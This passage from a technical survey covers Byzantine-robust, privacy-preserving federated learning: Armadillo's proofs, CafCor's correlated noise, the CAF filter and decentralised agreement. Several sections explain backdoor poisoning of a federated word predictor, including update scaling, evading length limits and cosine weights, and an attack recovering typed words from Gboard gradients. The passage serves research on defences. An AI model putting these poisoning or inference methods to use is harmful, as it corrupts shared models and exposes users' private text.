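The same equation limits the length of a whole update. For the update (3, 4) and a limit of 6, the client needs four squares that add up to 36 − 25 = 11, such as 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². Armadillo can also limit the largest entry, but then the client has to find four squares for every entry.

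Armadillo uses Bulletproofs, a proof system whose proofs stay short even for long updates. A proof about 16,384 numbers contains about 28 values, each the size of a commitment. The client computes the challenges itself by hashing its commitments, so it does not have to wait for the verifier.

### Earlier systems

Prio (2017) let clients split their data among several servers, which jointly checked a proof that the data was valid. EIFFeL (2022) needed only one server because the clients checked one another's proofs. As Ma and colleagues point out, each client's communication then grows with n² times the length of the update, which is too much for phones. RoFL (2023) added range proofs to ordinary secure aggregation. This takes far less communication, but the server has to abandon the round if any proof fails, so one Byzantine client can stop a round by deliberately sending an invalid proof.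 ACORN-robust (2023) removes cheating clients and continues the round, but finding them takes about ten exchanges between the server and the clients.

### One round of Armadillo

Armadillo uses a form of encryption in which adding encrypted numbers also adds their keys. To encrypt a number x with a key s, a client computes

a · s + e + Δ · x

where a and Δ are public and e is a small random error. Suppose a = 17 and Δ = 100. One client encrypts 3 with the key 5 and the error 1, which gives 85 + 1 + 300 = 386. Another encrypts 4 with the key 9 and the error 2, which gives 555. The server adds these to get 941. If it learns that the keys add up to 14, it subtracts 17 · 14 = 238 and gets 703. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the errors and leaves 700, so the sum of the two numbers is 7.

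A real key consists of 256 numbers, however long the update is. The server can therefore add up the long encrypted updates by itself and needs help only with the short keys. Randomly chosen clients, the helpers, provide it:

1. Each client encrypts its update with a new key and splits the key into secret shares, one per helper. A single polynomial carries all 256 numbers, so each helper gets only one number.
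2. The client sends the encrypted update and the encrypted shares to the server. It adds proofs that it encrypted the update correctly, that the shares lie on a suitable polynomial, and that the update is within the limits.
3. The server drops every client whose proofs fail and forwards the other clients' shares to the helpers.
4. Each helper decrypts its shares, compares them with the clients' commitments and reports any client that sent it a false share.
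5. The server announces which clients to exclude. Each helper adds up its shares from the remaining clients and returns the total.
6. The server works out the sum of the keys from these totals and decrypts the sum of the updates.

Steps 4 and 5 deal with a client that commits to one share but sends a helper a different one. If one helper counted this client and another left it out, their totals would not lie on the same polynomial, and the server could not recover a meaningful sum. All honest helpers must therefore exclude the same clients.

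A dishonest helper might try to exclude honest clients with false complaints, so a helper that complains has to reveal the share it received. The server encrypts that share again with the helper's public key and checks whether the result matches what the client sent. A helper can also return a false total, which the server corrects with the same kind of decoding as in BREA. A client that loses its connection after step 2 doesn't disrupt the protocol, because the helpers already hold its shares.

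If a fraction δ of the helpers drop out and a fraction η are Byzantine, the number of helpers must exceed

256 / (1 − δ − 3η)

Each Byzantine helper counts three times, once because it may pool its shares with others and twice because correcting a false total takes two extra totals. Ma and colleagues use 512 helpers in their tests. If a tenth of these drop out, Armadillo can tolerate fewer than about 13 percent being Byzantine.

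### What the proofs cost

The table gives the time in seconds that a client needs for its proofs on one processor core.

| What the client proves | 1,024 parameters | 16,384 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry within its limit | 1.74 | 14.12 |
| Length within its limit | 0.09 | 1.26 |
| Correct encryption | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| Correct shares | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Everything else a client does takes less than a tenth of a second. The server needs under 5 seconds on eight cores. With 1,000 clients, a helper spends about 1.2 seconds decrypting shares.

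These models are tiny. Three of the four proofs take time roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a client would need about 28 minutes per round for the network with 1.66 million parameters from earlier examples. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models on phones and consider large language models out of scope.

Armadillo gives communication only as growth rates, but its settings allow an estimate. Each encrypted entry is 253 bits long, about eight times the usual 32. For a model with 1.66 million parameters, a client would upload about 53 megabytes instead of 6.7, plus one encrypted share per helper.

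Armadillo's main advantage over ACORN-robust is that it needs 3 exchanges instead of 9 to 13. In each exchange the server has to wait for slow phones, and it loses clients if it doesn't wait long enough. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, where up to a tenth could drop out in total, the server waited 12 seconds with Armadillo and 90 to 130 seconds with ACORN-robust. Including computation, Armadillo was 5 to 7 times as fast. The figures for ACORN-robust are estimates, because its designers never implemented it.

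The privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, although it may collude with some clients. A dishonest server could, for example, send each client a different model and use the differences to single out one client's update. As a defense, Ma and colleagues suggest a majority vote in which each client sends the helpers a short fingerprint of the model it received, and the helpers leave out clients whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

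### How much harm fits inside the limit

If four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and the limit is 1.5, the malicious client can no longer send 10, but it can still send −1.5. The average of all five updates is then 0.56, compared with 1.075 for the honest four.

If no update may be longer than C, then f Byzantine clients out of n contribute at most fC/n to the average, even if they all push in the same direction. With C = 1, the bound is 0.1 for ten Byzantine clients in 100 and 0.001 for one in 1,000.

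Whether 0.1 is a lot depends on the honest clients. Their updates may each have a length close to 1 but point in different directions, so that they average out to a vector of length 0.05. One attacker among 100 clients then reduces the progress in that direction from 0.05 to about 0.04. Ten attackers reverse it, because 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 is less than 10. If g is the length of the honest average, the model still moves the right way as long as

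f/n < g / (g + C)

which is 4.8 percent here. As training goes on, g shrinks, and with it the share of attackers that the limit can withstand. SignSGD has the same problem.

A limit on single entries is less effective by itself. If no entry may exceed 0.01, an update with 1.66 million parameters can still have a length of 0.01 × √1,660,000, or about 13. Neither limit stops the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which is designed to stay within the range of honest updates.

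Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple defences that take little computation are enough in production, where an attacker can compromise only a tiny share of millions of devices. The formula supports this claim for attacks meant to ruin the whole model. With one Byzantine client in 1,000, an honest average of length 0.05 is 50 times as large as the attacker's contribution.

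Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), however, write in *ByzSFL* that checks on length fall short of true Byzantine robustness. Ma and colleagues accept that sophisticated attacks get past such limits, but recommend the limits as a practical first line of defence against simple attacks. The case against relying on a limit is strongest for back-doors, which leave the model's general accuracy intact and may need very few attackers.

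### A back-door in a word predictor

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained a word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users. They treated each user as a client and picked 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete certain phrases with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, still uses a version of this sentence.

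The attacker takes the current model G and trains it into a model X that contains the back-door. It then sends 100 · (X − G). Averaging divides this by about 100, and the honest updates largely cancel near the end of training, so the new model is close to X. One attacker in one round raised the back-door's success rate to almost 100 percent without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy.

The success rate then fell gradually, but even a weak back-door worked for more than 20 rounds. In this network, 94 percent of the parameters describe individual words, and of these, each client changes only the ones for words in its own text. If the attacker's phrase is rare, honest clients hardly ever overwrite the parameters for its words.

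Eight attackers, about 0.01 percent of the clients, achieved an average success rate of 50 percent over 100 rounds. The server picks 100 clients per round, so the chance that it picks at least one attacker is about 1 percent in any round and 62 percent over 100 rounds.

A tight limit prevents the hundredfold enlargement. Suppose X − G has a length of 0.5 and the limit is 1. The attacker would need to send an update of length 50 to move the model all the way to X, but it can only double X − G, which moves the model 2 percent of the way. Ten attackers in the same round could move it 20 percent of the way. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest lengths almost completely stopped back-door attacks that relied on enlarged updates.

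But all these smaller updates pass the check. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe how an attacker can enlarge its update up to the server's limit, or train the back-door with a penalty for anything the server might flag as unusual. They report that the attack still succeeds when the attacker enlarges its update too little to replace the model completely. So under a limit, an attacker who would otherwise need one lucky round needs several attackers or repeated participation, and honest training works against the attack between attempts.

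The other defences they considered did not solve the problem either. Krum made the attack more effective. Differential privacy for each client weakened it, but also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

Allouah and colleagues cite this experiment as an attack by two phones on a keyboard with 20,000 clients. The share of attackers is about the same as in the original experiment, but that was a simulation of word prediction with Reddit users. They also write, mistakenly, that Suliman and Leith later reproduced the attack against Gboard at production scale. Suliman and Leith studied how a server can read what people type.

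### Reading what a Gboard user typed

In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the word predictor from the Gboard app and tested it offline. The model gives each of 9,502 words a probability of coming next. Each word has its own bias, a number that raises or lowers its probability, and the gradient for this bias shows whether the user typed the word.

Suppose there are only three words, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the user types the third. The gradients for the three biases are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so only the typed word has a negative gradient. Over a longer text the gradients add up, and a typed word's total usually stays negative because the model gives the word little probability elsewhere. For the sentence "learning online is not so private", picking the words with negative gradients recovered exactly the six words.

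The server orders the words by using the client's updated model to predict which of them is most likely to come next. It builds candidate sentences this way and keeps those that the update made much more likely. In tests with 16 to 256 short text messages, the server recovered the words about as well after many local training steps as after one, although FedAvg's local training does protect against some attacks on images. Local noise helped only at levels that also ruined the model. Words outside the model's dictionary stayed hidden, which protects many names.

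In October 2022, Suliman and Leith knew of no real system that used secure aggregation. They also argued that it adds little if Google runs both the server and the service that certifies the clients' keys, because Google could then group one real phone with fake clients and subtract the fake clients' updates from the total. Armadillo also depends on a service that certifies keys.

Gboard's protection has improved since then. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, June 2023) describes how Google brought both secure aggregation and differential privacy to the keyboard's users. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), all of Gboard's next-word prediction neural networks had differential privacy guarantees by then, and Google would require them for every new language model of this kind.

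Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect what users type, but they do not verify that a phone computed its update honestly. Differential privacy limits how much each client can influence the model. If the phones apply this limit themselves and secure aggregation hides the result, a compromised phone can skip it. Range proofs like Armadillo's would let the server check that each hidden update is within the limit, but they would add seconds or minutes of computation on every phone.

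### Proving a weight instead of a length

Clients can also prove things other than the length of their updates. In ByzSFL, each client computes its own weight for the average and proves that the weight is correct. The weight is calculated with FLTrust, the rule that RFLPA also uses, and depends on the cosine of the angle between the client's update and one that the server computes on clean data.

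Because the clients do this work, the servers only have to add encrypted numbers. Encryption that supports only addition is often at least 85 times as fast as encryption that supports any computation. Fan and colleagues report that ByzSFL is about 100 times as fast overall as existing systems. ByzSFL uses two servers, while Armadillo needs only one.

An update can have a correct weight and still be harmful. Each client needs the server's comparison update to compute its weight, so an attacker has it too. The attacker can build an update that points mostly in the server's direction and add a backdoor component at a right angle to it. If the result has a cosine of 0.96 with the server's update, the backdoor component can be 28 percent as long as the whole update, since 0.96² + 0.28² = 1. An honest client with unusual data might have a cosine of only 0.5 and would count for about half as much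 as the attacker.

FLTrust also needs clean data. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) object in *SLVR* that zero-knowledge checks support only a limited range of conditions, and they propose testing updates with the clients' own private data.

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, July 2026) checks the servers' work instead. Clients encrypt their updates so that decryption requires every server. The servers apply Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust or a limit on each update's length, and check one another's calculations against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, an honest server refuses to decrypt and the round stops. One honest server can therefore block a false result, but one dishonest server can also halt training.

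To avoid comparing encrypted numbers, the servers multiply them by a secret random number r, decrypt the products and compare those. If three clients have the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and r is 50, the differences between them appear as 5, 5 and 10. Multiplying by r preserves the order of the differences, and the rules use only the order.

It also preserves their ratios, and for Krum and the trimmed mean the servers see such differences for every parameter they handle. Two accomplices whose values differ by a known amount could help a server estimate r. Kasyap and colleagues add random numbers to prevent this, but these must be too small to change the order, so a server could still estimate r closely.

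The commitments are a more serious weakness. Each client publishes gᵘ for every entry u of its update, where g is public, without adding a random number. Anyone can therefore find u by looking up gᵘ in a table of powers of g, as with BREA.

PRoVEFL enforces simple limits quickly. With two servers, 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, each client needed 0.73 seconds and sent 20 megabytes to enforce a limit on the size of each entry. ELSA, an earlier two-server system, needed 38 seconds and 258 megabytes per client. Other rules require more communication than a limit on length. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the length limit took 0.005 gigabytes, compared with 0.26 for FLTrust, 2.3 for the trimmed mean and 13 for Krum.

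Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90 percent without an attack and fell only slightly when up to 40 percent of the clients were Byzantine. One of the two attacks tested was a backdoor, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a backdoor attack succeeded.

### Proving that the training was honest

A stronger proof would show that a client computed its update by following the training procedure on some set of examples. A Byzantine client could then no longer send an arbitrary update, but it could still train on false examples.

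This would be a real restriction. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues proved, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that arbitrary updates can harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data can. In the Reddit experiment, an attacker who could only poison data also needed far more clients to match the success rate that eight achieved with arbitrary updates. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives it as 2.5 percent of all clients, or about 2,100.

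*SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, finds that methods for proving correct aggregation are comparatively mature, while proofs of training still require a lot of computation and rarely work for models of modern size.

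## CafCor: adding noise for privacy before a robust rule

Armadillo's proofs take seconds even for small models, and they do not stop the finished model from revealing whose data went into it. Local noise, which each client adds to its own update, protects against both a curious server and anyone who later examines the model, but it makes false updates harder to detect. CafCor, an algorithm from 2025, coordinates the clients' noise so that much of it cancels in the average.

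### Noisy votes

A sign vote is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose each honest client reverses its vote with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 26.9 percent at ε = 1. A client then sends plus 73.1 percent of the time if its true vote is plus, and 26.9 percent of the time if its true vote is minus. The ratio is e, or about 2.7, which is the most that differential privacy allows at ε = 1.

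If a client's true vote is right with probability p, its noisy vote is right with probability

1/2 + (p − 1/2) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

For p = 0.8 and ε = 1, this is 0.64. Byzantine clients have no reason to add noise, so they still vote for the wrong sign every time. The table applies the threshold for sign votes, 1 − 1/(2p), to the noisy votes.

| ε per vote | Chance that a client reverses its vote | Chance that its noisy vote is right | Limit on the Byzantine fraction |
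|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 80.0% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 77.2% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 57.3% | 12.8% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 51.5% | 2.9% |

With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the correct sign had a majority on all but one in 4,500 parameters without noise, but on only about 56 percent of them with noise at ε = 1.

These figures are for one parameter in one round. If a client votes on d parameters, the simplest way to bound its total ε is to add up the ε of every vote. For a network with 1.66 million parameters and ε = 1 per vote, the total is 1.66 million, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Under tighter accounting, the total grows roughly with √d when the ε per vote is small. Keeping the total at 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵ for this network still requires an ε of about 0.00016 per vote, which lowers the limit on the Byzantine fraction to about 0.005 percent,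 or one client in 20,000. Each further round adds to the total.

### A lower limit on the error

Better algorithms can reduce this loss but not remove it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, considered clients that do not trust the server and must estimate the mean of their data. They proved that the squared error is at least of the order of

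(f/n)/ε² + d/(ε²n) + (f/n)G²

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Each term has a separate cause:

- **Heterogeneity, (f/n)G².** This is the floor that differences between honest clients' data, measured by G², set even without noise.
- **Privacy, d/(ε²n).** Each client adds noise with a variance of about 1/ε² to each of d parameters, and averaging over n clients divides the total by n. This error remains even if every client is honest.
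- **Privacy and robustness together, (f/n)/ε².** This joint term appears only when a system has to provide both.

The original theorem protects single records instead of a client's whole dataset. If each client holds m records, it divides the two terms containing ε by m². The shorter form above, which leaves out m, comes from a later paper by the same group. The theorem also assumes very strong privacy, with ε below about 0.007 for 100 clients holding 1,000 records each. The joint term on its own holds for any ε below 1.

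When the joint term dominates, halving ε cuts the tolerable Byzantine fraction to a quarter of its previous value. If 20 percent of the clients are Byzantine and ε = 1, the joint term is 0.2. At ε = 0.5, it stays at 0.2 only if the fraction falls to 5 percent, since 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

How often this happens depends on the robust rule. The bound for the median or the trimmed mean has an extra factor of d in the joint term. The table compares the terms for 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, at ε = 1. It leaves out constants, so only their ratios are meaningful.

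| Parameters | Privacy term | Joint term, best possible rule | Joint term, median or trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 69 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 1,660,000 | 16,600 | 0.1 | 166,000 |

With the best possible rule, the joint term matters only if the model has fewer parameters than there are Byzantine clients (f). For any real neural network, the noise needed for privacy adds far more error than the joint term. With the median or the trimmed mean, the joint term is f times the privacy term regardless of model size, so stronger privacy sharply reduces the number of Byzantine clients for which the guarantee is useful.

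### Where the joint term comes from

The reasoning behind filters such as RandEigen gives the right size for the joint term. If a fraction p of the updates is false, they can shift the average by about √(pV) while adding only V to the variance. Privacy noise already gives honest updates a variance of about 1/ε², so attackers can add that much without standing out. Setting V = 1/ε² gives a squared shift of about p/ε², which is the joint term with p = f/n.

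Allouah and colleagues prove this without assuming a particular attack. They take any algorithm that is both private and robust and run it on one real dataset and n − 1 invented ones. Of the invented datasets, f contain only −1 and the rest contain only +1. The real dataset's mean lies between −1 and +1, so wherever the output falls, at least f invented datasets have means at least as far from the output as the real mean is.

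Any n − f of the clients could be the honest ones, so the algorithm's output must be close to the mean of every group of n − f datasets. The output therefore also estimates the real dataset's mean, with a squared error at most about n/f times the algorithm's own. By an earlier theorem, any private estimate of the mean of m records has a squared error at least of the order of 1/(ε²m²). Because the algorithm is private, its own error must be at least about f/n times this amount.

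### SMEA: the best error at an impractical cost

Allouah and colleagues designed a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) to show that an algorithm can reach the lower bound. The server considers every group of n − f updates and measures each group's variance along the direction in which its updates vary most. It then averages the updates in the group where this variance is smallest.

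SMEA avoids the extra factor of d because its error depends on the largest variance along any one direction instead of the total over all parameters. Noise with a variance of 1 in each of 431,080 parameters has a total variance of 431,080, but the largest variance along any one direction among 90 honest clients is about 4,900.

More rounds of training do not remove the noise. Each round reveals a little more about the data, so for a fixed total ε the noise variance in each round has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Averaging over the rounds reduces the variance by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

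The number of groups makes SMEA impractical. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, there are about 17 trillion groups, and the number of steps in the exact calculation for each group grows with d³. The only experiment used seven clients, three of them Byzantine, which gives 35 groups. It trained a logistic regression model with 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites.

Accuracy was around 80 percent at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75 percent at ε = 0.19, or slightly less under the *Fall of Empires* attack. These values of ε are for single-record privacy. An older filter that runs much faster gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that SMEA's exhaustive search is worth the extra computation. The experiment was also a poor test of the joint term, because with 69 parameters and three Byzantine clients the privacy term is 23 times as large as the joint term.

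### Noise that cancels between clients

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, made both the noise and the filter more practical. Their algorithm, CafCor, works as follows:

1. Before training, each pair of clients agrees on a secret seed, from which both can generate the same random numbers.
2. In each round, every client computes a gradient and shortens it if it is longer than a fixed limit.
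3. For each pair, one client adds a vector of shared noise to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Every client also adds some independent noise of its own.
4. Each client averages the result with its earlier ones, as in client momentum, and sends this average to the server.
5. The server combines what it receives with a filter called CAF.

Combining noise that sums to zero with a smaller independent part goes back at least to *Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise* (2019), which did not have to handle Byzantine clients the way CafCor does.

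The shared noise resembles the masks of secure aggregation, but masks make updates unreadable, while CafCor's noise is small enough for the server to compare them. If a client drops out, the noise it shared with the others stays in the average and makes it noisier, whereas a leftover mask would make the average useless.

Suppose there are 100 clients, and each shared noise vector and each client's independent noise have a variance of 1 per parameter. The noise in a single update then has a variance of 100. If all clients are honest, the shared noise cancels in the average, leaving a variance of only 0.01. By the paper's privacy formula, purely local noise that protects the clients equally well would leave a variance of about 0.5, or 50 times as much.

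Byzantine clients reduce this advantage. Suppose ten of the 100 clients are Byzantine, they tell the server their secrets, and the filter removes exactly those ten. Each honest update still contains the noise it shared with them, so the noise variance of the honest average is (10 + 1)/90, or about 0.12. Local noise that gave the same privacy would have a variance of about 0.51. CafCor's noise variance is then about a quarter of that of local noise, compared with a fiftieth when there are no Byzantine clients.

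The cancellation also does not help the filter, which has to compare single updates. In this example their noise has a variance of 100, compared with 45.5 for equally protective local noise. The error bound therefore still contains the joint term:

(f + 1)d/(n²ε²) + f/(nε²) + (f/n)G²

CafCor reduces the privacy term, which is d/(nε²) with local noise. With ten Byzantine clients among 100, CafCor's term is 11 percent of the local-noise term.

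The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol and that fewer than half of the clients collude with it. A dishonest server could group one real client with only fake ones, as in the attack on secure aggregation, and subtract all the shared noise. Only the independent noise, with a variance of 1 in the example, would then protect the real client.

### The CAF filter

CAF stands for covariance-bound agnostic filter. Like RandEigen, it looks for the direction in which the updates vary most and does not need to know the variance of honest updates. But it lowers the weights of suspicious updates gradually, instead of removing updates at random:

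1. Every update starts with a weight of 1.
2. The server computes the weighted mean and finds the direction of greatest variance.
3. If this variance is the smallest so far, the server stores the mean.
4. It reduces each update's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the mean along this direction. The farthest update's weight drops to zero.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, and then returns the stored mean.

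Suppose the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10. The initial mean is 2.86. The update of 10 is farthest from it, so its weight drops to zero, while the other weights fall only to between 0.92 and 0.95. The new weighted mean is 1.077, and the server stores it because the variance is now far smaller. One more reduction brings the total weight below 3, and the server returns the stored mean of 1.077, which is close to the honest mean of 1.075.

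CAF's error bound has the same form as SMEA's and is 1.5 times as large, but CAF needs only about 2f passes instead of a search through trillions of groups. The computation for exact CAF still grows as f(nd² + d³), which is on the order of 10¹⁸ steps per round for 431,080 parameters and ten Byzantine clients. Allouah and colleagues therefore used power iteration in their tests, as RandEigen does. This reduces the growth to fnd log d, or less than 10 billion steps, and they state that the guarantee still holds up to a constant factor.

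Each client also has to generate the shared noise, which takes about 166 million random numbers per round with 100 clients and 1.66 million parameters, and ten times as many with 1,000 clients. The upload is the same size as an ordinary update because the clients exchange seeds only once.

### How CafCor performed

The main tests trained a network with 431,080 parameters for 30 rounds on 100 clients, five or ten of them Byzantine. The honest clients had similar data. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, with five Byzantine clients that did not share their secrets with the server, CafCor reached 83 percent accuracy on MNIST and 72 percent on Fashion-MNIST. Plain averaging reached the same accuracies when there were no attackers and a trusted server added the noise. With only local noise, plain averaging reached roughly 30 percent at most.

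When the five Byzantine clients shared their secrets with the server, accuracy fell by 8 points on MNIST but hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. This collusion did more damage with ten Byzantine clients.

The privacy in these tests was weak. For a client's whole dataset, ε ranged from 26.4 to 27.8 on MNIST and was 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. At ε = 26.4, one client's data can make an outcome about 290 billion times as likely. The paper's privacy theorem covers only values below 9.2 with the δ used here, so Allouah and colleagues had to calculate ε numerically. The results show that correlated noise is much better than local noise, but they don't show that CafCor trains well under strong privacy.

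A second set of tests compared CAF with other robust rules. These tests assumed a trusted server, so the clients needed less noise, and protected single records at ε = 13.7. With ten honest clients and three or five Byzantine clients that trained on wrong labels, CAF reached about 90 percent accuracy on both datasets, almost the same as without an attack. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached just above 50 percent at best. Multi-Krum matched CAF on Fashion-MNIST under this attack but did much worse when the attackers reversed the signs of their updates.

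CAF cannot make up for strong local noise. Touat and colleagues added independent local noise before applying CAF or the median, with 11,850 clients, 24 percent of them Byzantine. When the attackers reversed their signs, both combinations did worse than Giskard, a later system that adds noise after aggregation, by about 56 percent at ε = 10 and 3 percent at ε = 100.

### What a trusted server would change

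The combined penalty for privacy and robustness is much smaller if the clients trust the server to see their updates. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) analysed this case in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*. In their algorithm, ByzULDP, the server mixes each update with the previous round's result, takes the trimmed mean and adds noise once. The mixing limits how much one client can change the result in a round, so the server can add less noise.

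When a model has more parameters than there are clients, and f of the n clients are Byzantine, they multiply the privacy error by at most about 1 + f/n in ByzULDP's bound and 1 + f in CafCor's. With 250 Byzantine clients among 1,000, these factors are 1.25 and 251. ByzULDP's bound is of the best possible order for strongly convex problems, in which the error curves upwards everywhere, but neural networks do not meet this condition.

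Xiang and colleagues also tested both algorithms with 250 Byzantine clients among 1,000, where each client had images from only two classes. CafCor was among the best methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without noise, but under differential privacy it did worse than ByzULDP with the trimmed mean. The comparison is uneven because CafCor hides exact updates from the server and ByzULDP does not. The high share of attackers also hurts CafCor. If all 250 reveal their secrets, more than a third of the variance of purely local noise remains under its privacy formula, even with the best split between shared and independent noise.

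The trimmed mean works well in ByzULDP, which adds noise after aggregation, but badly in CafCor, which adds it before. In ByzULDP, the trimmed mean sorts exact values, and one client can change the result only by an amount that shrinks as the number of clients grows. In CafCor, it would have to sort noisy values, and its error bound would be about n times as large as CAF's.

### Can a system be robust, private and efficient?

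Allouah and colleagues argue in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* that no system can be private, robust and efficient against worst-case attackers. They rely on the lower bound to show the conflict between privacy and robustness, and on practical experience for efficiency. SMEA reaches the best possible error but takes too long to compute, while the median and the trimmed mean are fast but lose accuracy when clients add noise.

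Encryption avoids adding noise to the updates, but one cited system took over two minutes to compute an encrypted trimmed mean for nine clients and 713,000 parameters. An encrypted plain average took 1/110 of that time, even for a larger model. Using only some of the clients reduced the trimmed mean's time to 39 seconds.

They recommend that designers choose two of privacy, robustness and efficiency, and state how far they relax the third. Groups of hospitals, for example, often choose privacy and efficiency over robustness, but Allouah and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning a tenth of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85 percent to below chance. Vehicle fleets need robust updates within a tenth of a second, so they give up privacy.

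Designers can also relax the assumptions about who might attack:

- **Shared secrets.** Clients trust most other clients not to collude with the server, as in CafCor.
- **A trusted shuffler.** An intermediary mixes the clients' messages so that the server cannot tell who sent which, and each client can add less noise. The server could then no longer keep a record of each client's behaviour, which weighted votes require.
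- **Weaker attackers.** The designer assumes that Byzantine clients can coordinate only to a limited extent. The guarantee then fails if they coordinate better than expected.

The case is weakest on efficiency. The lower bound limits accuracy, not computing time, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm with the best possible error. CAF already comes close to this. The position paper calls the cubic growth of CAF's computing time in d a bottleneck, but the version in CafCor's tests avoids it. For large models, most of the accuracy loss in the bound comes from local privacy alone and would remain even if every client were honest.

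The evidence that privacy and robustness conflict is stronger. The error rate in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) also splits into one part due to noise, one due to robust aggregation and one that mixes the two.

However, all of these bounds concern the error on the training data. The error on new data also includes the generalization error, which is the gap between the two. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that adding noise can widen or narrow this gap. When privacy is weak, more noise widens it, because Byzantine clients can still detect whether a particular record is in the training data and use this knowledge in their attack. Once the noise is strong enough to prevent this, adding more narrows the gap.

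The gap must eventually shrink as privacy gets stronger. If the loss on any example has a maximum, differential privacy limits the gap to (e^ε − 1 + δ) times that maximum. At ε = 0.1, this is about 10.5 percent of the maximum loss, while at ε = 1 the limit exceeds the maximum and is useless. But strong noise still raises the training error, so a smaller gap does not by itself make the model more accurate on new data. For example, a model that has learned nothing has zero gap because it does equally badly on old and new examples.

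## Giskard: finding the median by repeated private votes

CafCor relies on a server that computes one result and sends it to everyone. In decentralised learning, the clients send updates directly to one another. This removes a single point of failure and the operator's control over what the model learns, but the clients must then agree on a result while some of them lie. Giskard, a protocol from June 2026, lets them agree without revealing any update. It finds the median of each parameter through a series of yes-or-no votes and adds privacy noise only to the vote counts.

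### Agreeing on one result

Without a server, a Byzantine client can send an update of 10 to some clients and −10 to others. If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, clients that receive 10 compute a median of 1.1, and clients that receive −10 compute 1.0. The two groups' models then differ, and further rounds can widen the gap.

Byzantine agreement protocols solve this by ensuring that all honest clients end with the same value, but they are slow. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, note that exact agreement takes f + 1 rounds of messages even when all clients share a clock. When messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement if even one client may crash.

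Approximate agreement requires only that the honest clients' results lie within a small distance of one another. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues) introduced it as a variant of the Byzantine generals problem for real numbers. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proved that learning without a server is equivalent to a form of agreement on an average, so any limit on one also applies to the other.

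Many of these protocols start with consistent broadcast, which prevents a client from convincing different clients of different values. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) describes a version in which each client sends its value to everyone and then forwards everything it received. A client accepts a value only if n − f clients report it. With four clients, one of them Byzantine, acceptance requires three reports, at least two of them from honest clients. Accepting two conflicting values would require four honest reports, but there are only three honest clients. The same argument works whenever fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine.

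A liar can still get some clients to accept its value while others accept nothing from it, which is enough to keep the median from converging. Suppose four honest clients hold 0 and four hold 1. One liar gets only the first group to accept a 0, and another gets only the second group to accept a 1. The first group then sees five zeros and four ones, so its median is 0, while the second sees four zeros and five ones, so its median is 1, and the liars can repeat this forever.

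Taking a midpoint avoids the problem. Each client in the example has received nine values, at most one of them false, so it drops the lowest and the highest and takes the midpoint of the remaining range. Both groups get 0.5. In general, this at least halves the honest clients' range in every round, so ten rounds shrink it about a thousandfold. Cambus and colleagues used this idea in a rule that also stays near the geometric median. It reached over 78 percent accuracy in tests with ten clients, one of them Byzantine.

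### Where the result may lie

Clients could agree on a useless value, so a protocol also needs a validity condition, which limits where the result may lie. The traditional condition, convex validity, requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

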